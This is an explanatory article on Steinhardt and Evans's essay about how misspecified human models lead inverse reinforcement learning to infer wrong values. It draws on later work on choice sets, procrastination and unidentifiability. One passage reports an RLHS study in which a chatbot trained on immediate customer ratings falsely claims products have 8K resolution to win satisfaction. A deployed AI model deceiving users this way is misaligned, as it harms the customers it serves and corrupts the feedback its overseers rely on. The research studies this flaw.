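# Steinhardt and Evans on Model Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

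## Inferring values from behaviour, and what it means for the model to be wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The output is a reward function, which scores states of the world or actions. When the agent is a person, researchers treat that function as a representation of the person's values. In February 2017, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans published an essay on how this inference goes wrong, "Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning". They argued that a program with wrong assumptions about a person's options, knowledge, rationality or plans can easily infer the wrong values, even when it predicts the person's recorded behaviour well. They still called IRL "a promising route" overall, and hoped that researchers who knew of the pitfalls could anticipate them.

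Steinhardt was then a doctoral student at Stanford University, working with Percy Liang on reliable machine learning, and had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field. Evans was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Oxford, where his project aimed to learn preferences from people who plan imperfectly, procrastinate and act on impulse (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Owain Evans*). In a 2015 workshop paper from that project, Evans and colleagues had described everyday scenarios in which an algorithm that assumes the agent is optimal makes mistakes that "can get arbitrarily bad".

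The essay first appeared on Steinhardt's blog as the sequel to a more general post about statistical models. On 9 November 2018, Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, republished it on the AI Alignment Forum in a sequence of posts called Value Learning. Shah wrote in an introductory note that some of the problems it raises are practical. For example, a short record of each person's behaviour would not be a problem for someone who knew the person's entire policy, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

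### Why AI safety researchers turned to IRL

Steinhardt and Evans chose IRL because other researchers, most notably the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values. The proposal concerned future AI agents far more powerful than any person and acting on a far larger scale. Shah, who by then no longer agreed with the argument, later reconstructed it on the podcast AXRP (2020). On this reasoning, a superintelligent system would appear to maximise expected utility, so the task was to give it the right utility function, and IRL seemed a natural way to find it.

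Steinhardt and Evans acknowledged that the method also had a practical advantage. Supervised learning needs people to label many examples for each task, whereas IRL can potentially use any record of human behaviour. But values are a latent variable, a quantity in the model that nobody observes, so everything a program learns about them depends on the assumptions that connect values to actions.

### From a driver's actions to a reward function

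In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the program searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. IRL instead infers the reward function from the policy. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the set-up with a car. The state space S contains the car's possible locations and orientations, and the action space A contains the control signals for the steering wheel, brake and so on. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the car moves from state s to state s′ when the driver takes action a. Together, S, A and T make up a Markov decision process without its reward function.

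An expert then drives the car, and the recording is a trajectory, a list of states and the actions taken in them: (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ). The unknown is R, the reward function behind the driving, which might put one weight on arriving early and another on keeping clear of cyclists. In the Bayesian version of IRL the program begins with a prior P(R), which says how plausible each candidate reward function is before any driving takes place, and updates it by the rule

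P(R | data) ∝ P(R) · ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R).

Each recorded step contributes one factor to the product, the probability that a driver with reward function R would take the recorded action in the recorded state. The more likely a candidate R makes these actions, the more credible it becomes. The formula omits the transition probabilities because they are the same for every candidate R, but the program still needs them to calculate what a driver with a given R would do.

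Those factors come from the human model, which is the assumed link from a person's reward function to their behaviour. The researcher has to supply this model because the recording shows only which action the driver took, not how likely a driver with different values would have been to take it. The simplest model assumes that people always take the best available action. This assumption is brittle because one fumbled turn has probability zero under the driver's real reward function, and a single zero in the product rules that function out permanently.

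Researchers therefore usually assume noisy choice. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, cite the 2017 essay for the view that human models will probably always be somewhat wrong, and they give the standard form of the noise, softmax or Boltzmann rationality. For a person choosing c from a set of options C, it is

P(c | R, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

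where r(c) is the expected reward of option c under R and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The parameter β sets the size of the errors. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. In between, better options are more probable and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

A small example shows how much the program's conclusion depends on this assumption. Suppose a driver brakes at an amber light, and the program considers two reward functions that are equally plausible beforehand. Under the cautious one, braking is worth 2 and accelerating 0. Under the hurried one, braking is worth 0 and accelerating 1. With β = 1, the cautious driver brakes with probability 0.88 and the hurried driver with probability 0.27, so the program ends up 77% confident that the driver is cautious. The same action yields 95% confidence with β = 3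 and 54% with β = 0.1. Many programs estimate β along with R, which removes the need to guess its value but keeps the assumption that human error takes this form.

Full inference takes a lot of computation because the program must find the best policy for every candidate reward function, so most IRL systems approximate the Bayesian rule. These approximations add their own errors, but even an exact calculation would depend on the same model of the human.

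### Christiano's version of the problem

Steinhardt and Evans credit Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, with raising many similar points on his blog. In "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", Christiano supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to extract from the table any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano judged this problem "wide open" and said that researchers had made very little headway on the general case.

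The difficulty is separating a person's aims from their mistakes. A model that accurately predicts an expert driver is enough to match the expert's driving. To do better than the expert, a program also needs to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, because even a perfectly accurate model would only let it mimic the expert. In IRL the error model provides that information, so Christiano calls it "the main affair". Yet the error models in use were very simple, such as random noise in the observations or choices randomised with a bias towards better actions. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes shaped by evolution, and Christiano doubted that describing their departures from rationality would be any easier than describing human behaviour in full.

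Christiano granted that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains. A person driving from one place to another behaves roughly rationally, and the model can treat any deviations as noise. He thought such models probably could not work for designing a city or running a company. Like Steinhardt and Evans, he still regarded learning from users' behaviour as a promising approach to AI safety, partly because researchers could start building and testing such systems immediately.

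An obvious response is to write down the best available description of human biases and correct it as failures appear. This description would be better than assuming that humans act optimally, but it would still be incomplete and partly inaccurate, so a program relying on it would have a misspecified model. Shah used this suggestion to introduce Steinhardt's more general post about statistical models, which also appeared in the Value Learning sequence.

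### What misspecification means

The term "misspecified" comes from statistics. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* defines a model as well-specified if some setting matches the true distribution of the data, and misspecified if none does. If the model is well-specified and some technical conditions hold, choosing the parameters that predict best will recover the true ones as the data accumulate, but a misspecified model may have no true parameters to recover.

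Steinhardt's first illustration is a straight line fitted to data that follow a quadratic curve. For the curve y = x², the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 if the data are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, a slope of 5 if they are spread between 2 and 3, and a slope of 0 if they are spread between −1 and 1. Each line fits the curve fairly well within its own range but poorly in the others. At x = 5, for example, the first line gives a value just under 5, while the true value is 25. No single slope is correct, because the best fit depends on where the data fall.

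In the second example, an analyst wants to learn from purchase records how much consumers value different drinks. The model consists of recorded facts about the consumer and the drinks, the consumer's latent utility function, and the purchase. The analyst adjusts the model until it predicts purchases well, then reads off the utilities. Suppose people prefer cold drinks on warm days, but nobody recorded the temperature. Steinhardt lists several possible effects, which in practice would probably occur together. The model may attribute the effect of temperature to a recorded fact that correlates with it, so if the warm days fell mostly at weekends, weekend shoppers would seem to especially like cold drinks. The model may become less certain about everyone's utilities. Or the fitted utilities may move closer together, so that random noise can explain the switching between hot and cold drinks.

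This case is worse than the line in one respect, because there was no true slope, whereas a consumer may well have real preferences. The fitted utilities can differ from those preferences even when the model predicts the purchases correctly. Steinhardt calls it a "notational sleight of hand" to treat the fitted variable as the consumer's actual utility function, since giving a variable that name does not make it correspond to anything in the consumer. People's preferences may not even have the form of a utility function. In IRL, the driver's situation takes the place of the recorded facts, the reward function replaces the utilities, and the driver's actions replace the purchases.

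Statistical models are usually misspecified. *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, an online notebook, gives the same definition and adds that there are "very few situations" in which anyone should think a model well-specified. The case is even stronger for models of human behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) list the most common of these as perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation (a related model of noisy choice), and they hold that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of them.

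### Overfitting, unidentifiability and the quality of the data

Misspecification is easy to confuse with two other sources of error. One is overfitting, which happens when a model is too flexible for a small set of data, so that chance variation drives the estimate. More data of the same kind cures overfitting, but it would not correct the misspecified line. With a million more points between 0 and 1, the estimated slope would only settle more firmly on 1.

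Unidentifiability arises when several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, which can happen even when the human model is correct. In the softmax formula, for example, doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of choices can distinguish a person with strong preferences and frequent lapses from one with mild preferences and rare ones. A Bayesian program with the right human model would keep both possibilities open, in proportion to their prior plausibility, whereas a misspecified human model can make the program nearly certain of a wrong reward function. Steinhardt and Evans describe unidentifiability and misspecification as related but distinct problems, and note that active learning, in which the program chooses what to observe or ask next, can help with identification.

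Adhyyan Narang, a reader of the "Latent Variables" post, disputed the diagnosis. He pointed out that even a well-specified model, if it had too little data to learn from, can predict well on ordinary data and badly on data that an adversary has altered. He concluded that the fault lies with limited data, meaning either too little data or plentiful data that are not rich enough to pin down the latent variables. Narang is right that a bad model can go unnoticed when the data are narrow. Points from the whole curve would show that the straight line is wrong, but no straight line would fit them. Narang also grants that the second kind of shortage, plentiful data that are not rich enough, occurs only when the model is misspecified. Better data can therefore at most show that someone needs to change the model.

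Another commenter on Steinhardt's post thought that a sufficiently capable AI would make the change itself. Given data from a parabola, it would try other kinds of curve and find that a quadratic fits best, and it could study human values in the same way. This works for the curve because the rival models predict different observations, but rival explanations of a person's behaviour may predict the same actions. A driver who brakes early may be cautious, or may want to arrive quickly and misjudge distances, and both explanations can assign the same probability to every press of the pedal. As Christiano had pointed out, accuracy is a good standard for choosing between predictions of behaviour, but it doesn't show which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

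## Wrong assumptions about a person's options, knowledge and rationality

A driver might brake early because the accelerator is sticking or because they saw a child whom the camera missed, rather than because they are cautious or bad at judging distances. Steinhardt and Evans grouped such cases by whether the program is wrong about the person's available actions, knowledge or reasoning.

### Options the person never had

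If a program's model of someone's options wrongly includes an action they couldn't have taken, the program may infer from their not taking it that they strongly want to avoid it. Suppose a commuter takes the bus five days in a row, and the model includes a train as an available option. The program starts with even odds on two reward functions, one that puts the bus 2 units above the train and one that puts the train 2 units above the bus. Under softmax choice with β = 1, each bus ride multiplies the odds that the commuter prefers the bus by e², or about 7.4, so five rides bring them to roughly 22,000 to 1. If the railway was closed all five days, the commuter would have taken the bus under either reward function, so the odds should have stayed even.

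The program may also have trouble telling which actions a person took. A car can record its driver's states and actions directly, but Steinhardt and Evans pointed out that YouTube videos and history books, which contain far more human behaviour, are not divided into states and actions. They gave the example of a video of two co-pilots flying a plane. The frames show only part of the situation and often skip forward in time, and an action may be as small as a nudge of the controls or a nod to the other pilot.

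Then someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. The blow is evidence about what the pilot values if it counts as a choice, but it may not be if it was only a reflex. Philosophers and neuroscientists might try to decide by studying the mental processes that came before it. In a program that uses an off-the-shelf action classifier, the classifier's labels determine which movements count as evidence. The program can't correct those labels from the video, because the video doesn't show the mental processes. So part of the human model comes from what looked like a routine image recognition step.

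Logs of computer use are cleaner, since a site such as Facebook can store both what was on the screen and every click and scroll. But many people can't use a computer well, and clicks are poor evidence of preferences about things like physical activity.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analysed a program that learns a reward function from people's choices between pairs of recorded episodes. The program sees only noisy observations, so it estimates the hidden state using a learned model of how the world changes. Errors in that model distort the state estimates and, through them, the learned reward. Zolnouri and Cayci proved a bound on the final error with one term that vanishes as people make more comparisons and another that depends on the accuracy of the learned model, which further comparisons do not improve.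 The proof assumes that the true dynamics are among those the model can represent and that the learned model is already close to them, so it covers a milder fault than misspecification.

### Testing the choice set

Freedman and colleagues studied mistakes about the choice set, the options a person chooses from. In their example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts, an expensive one with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one that contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer a taste for flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Even a perfect inventory of the shop would not have given the robot the right choice set, because the shopper could physically have bought the cheap pack but didn't notice it.

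Freedman and colleagues then ran simulations in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person with a known reward function demonstrated the best route in their own choice set, and a robot inferred the reward function while assuming a different set. The researchers measured regret, the true reward the robot lost by acting on this inference instead of the one it would have made with the correct set. Negative regret means the mistake helped. They sorted the mistakes into five classes and ran 24 trials of each.

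| Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Who had the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Both | 0.04 |
| Too large | Both | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Both | −0.001 |
| Too large | Only the robot's set | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | Only the robot's set | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the robot's mistake often didn't affect its performance. The high mean in the last row comes from a few trials with very high regret, and one trial with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of it.

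In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. One simulated person could choose between only two routes, both poor, and demonstrated the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot assumed a different set of options, which left out the other poor route and included shorter routes with less lava. The demonstrated route was the longest in that set and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava. This cannot happen if the person demonstrates the best route of all, or if the robot's set includes all the person's options and at least two of those options differ in value. In the second case, the robot's set contains a worse option that the person turned down.

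Some mistakes about a person's options are harmless on average. Freedman and colleagues proved that expected regret is exactly zero under two conditions. The person must give the same demonstration whether choosing from their actual options or from those the robot assumes, and the reverse case, with the two sets swapped, must be equally likely. Swapping the sets reverses the sign of the regret, so the harmful and helpful cases cancel out. This explains the symmetry of the first two rows.

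They suggested that designers should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes the worst class less likely. This advice does not help in the peanut example, where the robot's set was already too large. The shopper had in effect one option, but the robot assumed there was also a better one, so the purchase looked like the worst available. The experiments also drew most choice sets at random, whereas the options people overlook follow patterns. In another grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might who takes "goal" to mean "end". The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and this small mistake produced a regret of 0.666.

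### What the person knew

The program can't directly observe a person's beliefs or values. Steinhardt and Evans thought it reasonable to assume full knowledge when someone picks a favourite photo from a display, but not in most real tasks. For example, someone might walk to a café without knowing that it has closed. A program that assumes they knew will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk.

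A person might take a drug that is widely known to be ineffective because they believe it works, because they picked up the wrong pill, or because they want its side effects. A program that assumes the person has full knowledge rules out the first two explanations and infers that the person wants the side effects. The program can also mistake a sensible plan for an irrational one, as when a driver takes a detour to avoid a closed road that the program has no information about.

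A more careful human model would include the person's beliefs. The usual choice is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the person assigns probabilities to possible states of the world and updates them as evidence arrives. A POMDP can represent a walker who thinks the café is open. It handles the essay's third example less well, a person who keeps forgetting their passwords and has to reset them. A program observing the key-presses might infer that the person intends to reset passwords repeatedly. People forget some strings of characters and remember others, which an ideal Bayesian reasoner would not do, so a model that only limits the person's information does not describe them.

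People may also not know their own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who tries a range of genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. Standard IRL would treat the early choices as if the viewer already knew this. The paper instead studies what a program can learn from someone whose choices are improving, which depends on how the choices improve.

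The person might be a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. The program can do nearly as well as this person by assuming that their most recent action was the best one, but it cannot in general recover the rest of the reward function. The proof uses a learner who takes the same action every time. The record would be identical whether this learner valued only that action or valued all the actions equally. Similarly, watching only thrillers gives no evidence about whether a viewer ranks comedies second or last.

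The program can learn more if the person keeps making softmax errors while their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. It can apply the softmax formula in reverse to how often the person picks each option, since the occasional inferior choices show how the person ranks the alternatives. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a bound showing that the average error shrinks over time if the person learns quickly enough and keeps trying every option. They concede, however, that such a learner does not capture the bounded rationality of humans, and the calculation requires the right value of β and errors of exactly this form.

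Missing information also affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI using a reward model fitted to people's judgements of its outputs. Raters often judge advice before they know how it will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to simulate customers who consulted a chatbot about three products, bought one or none, and rated the service. True utility was positive if the customer bought a product that met their requirement, −1 if they bought one that didn't, and 0 if they bought nothing. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot falsely told a customer who required 8K resolution that two products had it. When customers saw a simulated outcome before rating the service, satisfaction and utility rose together.

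Raters can also be wrong about the AI they are training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who believes the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, but a car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it drives imperfectly. In an experiment, they changed people's beliefs about an agent's abilities and found a statistically significant change in those people's preferences. A preference for the cliff road may therefore reflect confidence in the car as much as a wish to arrive sooner.

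### Putting things off

Even someone who knows all the relevant facts may not act on their values. Steinhardt and Evans illustrated this with Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, for a reward of −1, or relax, for a reward of 0. Once she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. If Alice were rational, she would work on the first day if R were large enough and otherwise never. But Alice waits until the ninth day to do the task.

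Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's choices to two IRL models one day at a time. The "Optimal" model assumed that she acts optimally apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that R was less than the cost of the work, meaning that she did not care about the task. An assistant acting on this conclusion might have helped her to drop it. Alice then worked on the last day. An optimal agent with little noise would have worked at once or not at all, so the whole sequence fit the model only if her choices were very noisy. Such choices carry little information about R, so the model's average estimate of R returned almost to its prior value.

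The "Possibly Discounting" model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of an outcome at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply value falls. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them today. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days (worth about $3.44 today) to $100 in 30 days (about $3.23), but changes their mind and takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

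An example, with numbers that are not from the essay, shows how this produces Alice's delay. Let k = 1, and suppose the work has a utility of −1 and brings a reward of 4 two days later.

- Working today is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33.
- Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 4/4 = 0.5.

Alice therefore decides to work tomorrow. The next day, the calculation is the same, so she puts the task off again. On the last day, she would get nothing by waiting, so she works. Without discounting, the task is worth 3 whenever she does it, and the small penalty for delay makes her start on day 1.

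This calculation assumes that Alice expects to keep to her plan. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, call such an agent Naive and contrast it with a Sophisticated agent, who correctly predicts its own future choices. With the same numbers, a Sophisticated Alice would work on day 3 or day 4. She would foresee that if she had not worked by the end of day 4, she would wait until day 9. On day 3, she values working on day 9 at 0.30 and working at once at 0.33, so she would not let both days pass. A program that allows for discounting but assumes the wrong type of agent could still be wrong about when and why she works.

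In the simulation, the "Possibly Discounting" model never became confident that Alice did not care about the task. However, finishing late does not prove that someone discounts in this way. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, point out that if the cost of a task varies from day to day, a person with consistent preferences may wait for an easier day. They compare two people with thirty days to pay a parking fine. One weighs future costs and benefits as heavily as present ones, while the other multiplies future ones by 0.8. If their daily costs follow slightly different distributions, their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than 0.5%, and both have a chance of just over 73% of paying on the last day if they have not yet paid.

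An analyst who assumes the wrong distribution of costs can also find a bias that isn't there. In a second example, the person has no present bias, so the true multiplier is 1. An analyst who wrongly assumes normally distributed payoffs estimates it at 0.82, and the fit is so close that ordinary noisy data would hardly reveal the mistake. Steinhardt and Evans avoided this ambiguity by setting the cost of work at 1 every day, but a program observing a real person would not know the daily costs. It could therefore misjudge how to help Alice, who might welcome an earlier deadline if she is present-biased but would only be harmed by one if she is sensibly waiting for an easy day.

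### A program that infers biases as well as preferences

Evans and colleagues had already built a program that allowed for false beliefs and inconsistent planning together. It inferred an agent's preferences, beliefs, noise level, discount rate and type (Naive, Sophisticated or not discounting at all) from its route through a small grid containing a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two Donut Stores. On one route, the agent heads for the Cafe but eats at a Donut Store on the way. If the agent knows what is open, the program infers that the agent either chooses very noisily or is Naive and likes the Cafe somewhat more than donuts. A Naive agent's preference must be strong enough for it to set out for the Cafe but not so strong that it resists the donuts when it passes them.

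Another agent takes a long route to the Cafe. It may be Sophisticated and avoiding temptation or, if the Noodle Shop is closed, it may have been heading there because it thought the shop was open. The program assigns probability to both explanations because the route alone is consistent with either.

In a third case, an agent eats at the Donut Store twice and at the Cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the Cafe visit as noise. The full program, which allows for time inconsistency, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the Cafe, because its long route there suggests that it was avoiding a temptation it gave in to on the other two trips.

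Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements. They first showed 120 people either the donut route or the long route, after two earlier episodes suggesting that the agent preferred the Cafe. People rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the donut route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the long one. In a second experiment, 31 people explained a version of the donut route and 40 explained a version of the long route, without knowing the agent's tastes or whether its beliefs were accurate. The participants' three leading explanations for each route were the same as the program's, and both rankings placed false beliefs and simple preferences above inconsistent planning.

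In the last experiment, 50 people saw the agent choose donuts twice and the Cafe once, and 54% inferred that it preferred the Cafe. The reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result does not establish that most people would agree. But it does count against a rule that would have favoured donuts, namely that people value most what they choose most often.

The experiments tested whether the program interprets behaviour as people do, on the assumption that people interpret it well in simple, familiar situations. If human observers share a mistaken idea of why someone gives in to temptation, a program that matches their judgements will reproduce the mistake. Evans and colleagues therefore listed finding another standard to test against as a priority for further work.

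## Long-term plans, and why predicting people is not the same as learning their values

Alice's task lasted nine days, and the program had data on all of them. Many plans take months or years, and people do things they dislike along the way, such as studying every night to pass an exam. Steinhardt and Evans noted that records seldom cover a person's plan from start to end, and that a small error in modelling a long plan can make a wrong explanation predict better than the right one.

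### Snapshots of many people

Internet services mostly hold short stretches of behaviour from very large numbers of people. Econometricians distinguish such repeated cross-sections, which sample different people each time, from panel data, which follow the same people over time. Steinhardt and Evans illustrated the difference with election polls. Suppose Hillary Clinton gives a speech and her support rises by 2% in polls that question new people each time. Perhaps 2% of voters switched to her from Donald Trump, or perhaps 6% switched to her and 4% switched to him. Pollsters could find out which happened by asking the same voters before and after the speech.

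A program that infers values has the same problem. If one student is studying on a given evening and another is at a party, they may want different things, or they may have the same plan but different exam dates. Demographic information would allow comparisons within smaller groups, but Steinhardt and Evans were unsure this would be enough.

Companies such as Facebook and Google have long records of individuals, but only of their online activity. These records include a student's visits to course notes and Wikipedia, but mostly omit the exam and later internship that the student was working toward.

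As Shah noted, knowing a person's whole policy would remove this worry. The policy would include what the student would do in the exam room and what they would do if the university cancelled the exam. Nobody knows a real person's whole policy, so the problem remains in practice.

### Ninety-nine boring days

Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that correctly represents the person's goal could predict all 100, but two mistakes would make it less accurate than the first.

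Counting correct predictions leaves out how confident they were. The log score includes this. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to what happened, so higher is better and a confident mistake lowers the score a lot. The essay gives no log scores for this example, but suppose, for illustration, that the "enjoys boring tasks" model gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day. It scores 99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01, or about −5.60, and most of the loss comes from day 100. To beat it, a model with the right goal must give the actual behaviour a geometric mean probability above roughly 94.5% a day.

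The right model could fall short for reasons unrelated to the goal. If it overestimates how often the person takes a day off, and so gives the actual behaviour a probability of only 0.9 a day, it scores −10.54. A Bayesian program that started with even odds would then favour the explanation that the person loves boring tasks by about 140 to 1. Longer plans raise the average the right model needs. With the goal on day 1,000 and a rival that gives boring work a probability of 0.999, that average must be above 99.2%.

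The wrong model would stop predicting accurately if circumstances changed. If the person were offered a short cut to the goal, they would take it, but the program would predict that they would keep doing the boring work.

Steinhardt and Evans considered the objection that real behaviour is much richer than this example's choice between boring work and something else. Someone revising for an exam skips what won't be on it and works through past papers, while someone reading for pleasure has little reason to do either. A model with the right goal could predict these details, which would improve its log score.

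### What language models show about this objection

Steinhardt and Evans thought the objection reasonable, but replied with a case in which a similar expectation had failed. Linguists describe sentences as trees, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, without using the tree. According to the essay, the language models with the best log scores treated text essentially as this kind of chain, while models built on parse trees did worse or at least had not been widely adopted. They suggested that the tree matters only in uncommon cases, such as long or nested dependencies, so getting it right adds little to the score. Understanding people's plans might likewise add little to predictive accuracy.

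Later work has undercut part of this reply. *Transformer Grammars* (2022) compared three models with the same number of parameters and the same training data. On single sentences, the two that modelled parse trees along with the words had lower perplexity than the one that modelled words alone. (Perplexity is a measure of uncertainty calculated from the log score per word, so lower is better.) The more specialised tree model did less well on whole documents. Tree models also process longer sequences, so the gain might have come from extra computation. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) tested this by replacing the parse trees with trivial ones that always branch the same way. Perplexity got worse, and scores on tests of syntax fell significantly.

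In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built "tree-grams", which combine neighbouring words step by step in a hierarchy, though not the one a linguist's parse would give. Tree-grams predicted simple children's stories better than the n-gram methods tested, but deep transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, did better when more context was available.

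Most of those large models still process sentences strictly in sequence, as *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) points out, so the essay was right that designers would not adopt explicit trees. But a transformer can use far more context than an n-gram model, and it learns a great deal of syntax by predicting words. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) studied how this can happen in artificial languages. A short stretch of text may be ambiguous, but correlations over other distances resolve the ambiguity, and both convolutional networks and transformers learned the languages' hierarchical structure. So the history of language modelling is no longer evidence that the best predictor will ignore the underlying mechanism.

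It still suggests that a good score is weak evidence of which mechanism a model has learned. *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) found that models trained on the same data reached very similar perplexity but differed dramatically on tests of syntax. Looking inside the models has not settled which mechanism they learn. Researchers can often train small "probes" to read parse trees from a network's internal activations, but *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the probes may be picking up statistical cues instead of abstract syntax. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on 32 models and found that how accurately a probe recovered the trees did not predict how well the model told acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

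A large network trained to predict people might learn a lot about their goals, but its designers would still have to find those goals inside it. Linguists who probe a network for grammar can check their results against parsed sentences, but there is no comparable record of people's true values.

### Bob's cigarettes

A designer may not be able to avoid the difficulty of inferring values by training an AI to copy what people do. People and AI systems face different tasks, and even when the task is the same, the behaviour may not transfer. Steinhardt and Evans mention the difficulty of using the habits of 1930s drivers to improve a self-driving car.

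Steinhardt and Evans also argue that predicting someone's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning their values. Their example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may think he would start again anyway. Most people would not want an AI assistant to offer Bob cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans deny that withholding them would be paternalistic, since the assistant would not be imposing anyone else's values on Bob. He may not value smoking even though he would do it in almost any circumstances.

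The boring-task model fails as soon as a shortcut appears, so more varied data would reveal the error. Bob's case is harder because the theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted both predict that he will smoke, and the first stays accurate across a wide range of imagined circumstances. A standard IRL program would not learn his true values even from an infinite series of random scenarios. People choose between the two theories using their experience of addiction and their sense of what others care about, knowledge that is hard to state as a formal assumption.

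One commenter on the essay thought this way of describing Bob was confused. On the commenter's view, people who dislike one of their own preferences disown it by saying it isn't really theirs. Bob prefers smoking but believes that he prefers not to smoke, and a model goes wrong only if it assumes that the belief and the preference must match. This is a tidier description of a smoker who keeps failing to quit, but it fits the Bob who is in denial less well, because he is mistaken about his health, not his preferences. The designer must still decide whether the assistant should serve the preference or the belief, and Bob's behaviour does not show which to choose.

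### Many reward functions, one behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a theorem about this kind of difficulty. They call the human model a planner, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A program that doesn't know how rational someone is must infer the planner and the reward function together, and many pairs produce the same policy. Here are four such pairs for Bob, who can smoke or abstain and always smokes.

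| Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and smokes |
| 0 | 1 | Adds 2 to smoking because of addiction, then takes the higher total |

Every reward function fits every policy, because some planner always connects them, even if it is one like the third, which ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the program already had the whole policy, so neither the complete record that Shah imagined nor watching the person in more environments would help. The possible harm is also large. Whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

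When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function, and found that this does not help either. Describing Bob as someone who gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever he does takes barely more code than describing his behaviour. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner seek the lowest reward also adds almost no code, so simplicity can't separate a person's values from their exact opposite.

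They also conjectured that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A critic replied online that human behaviour is very complex, so the reasonable explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it. The critic added that the argument for the conjecture would also count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics. The objection is fair, but it applies only to the conjecture, which rests on informal arguments, and the result about opposite values does not depend on that conjecture.

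Information about how a person reaches a decision might do better. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player with a strong hand calls a confident opponent. She might want money and call because the cards favour her, or she might want to flatter him by losing and call because his confidence suggests that he has the winning hand. An observer could tell these motives apart in a computer program with clearly named variables, but a brain has no such labels, so someone would first have to work out what its parts represent.

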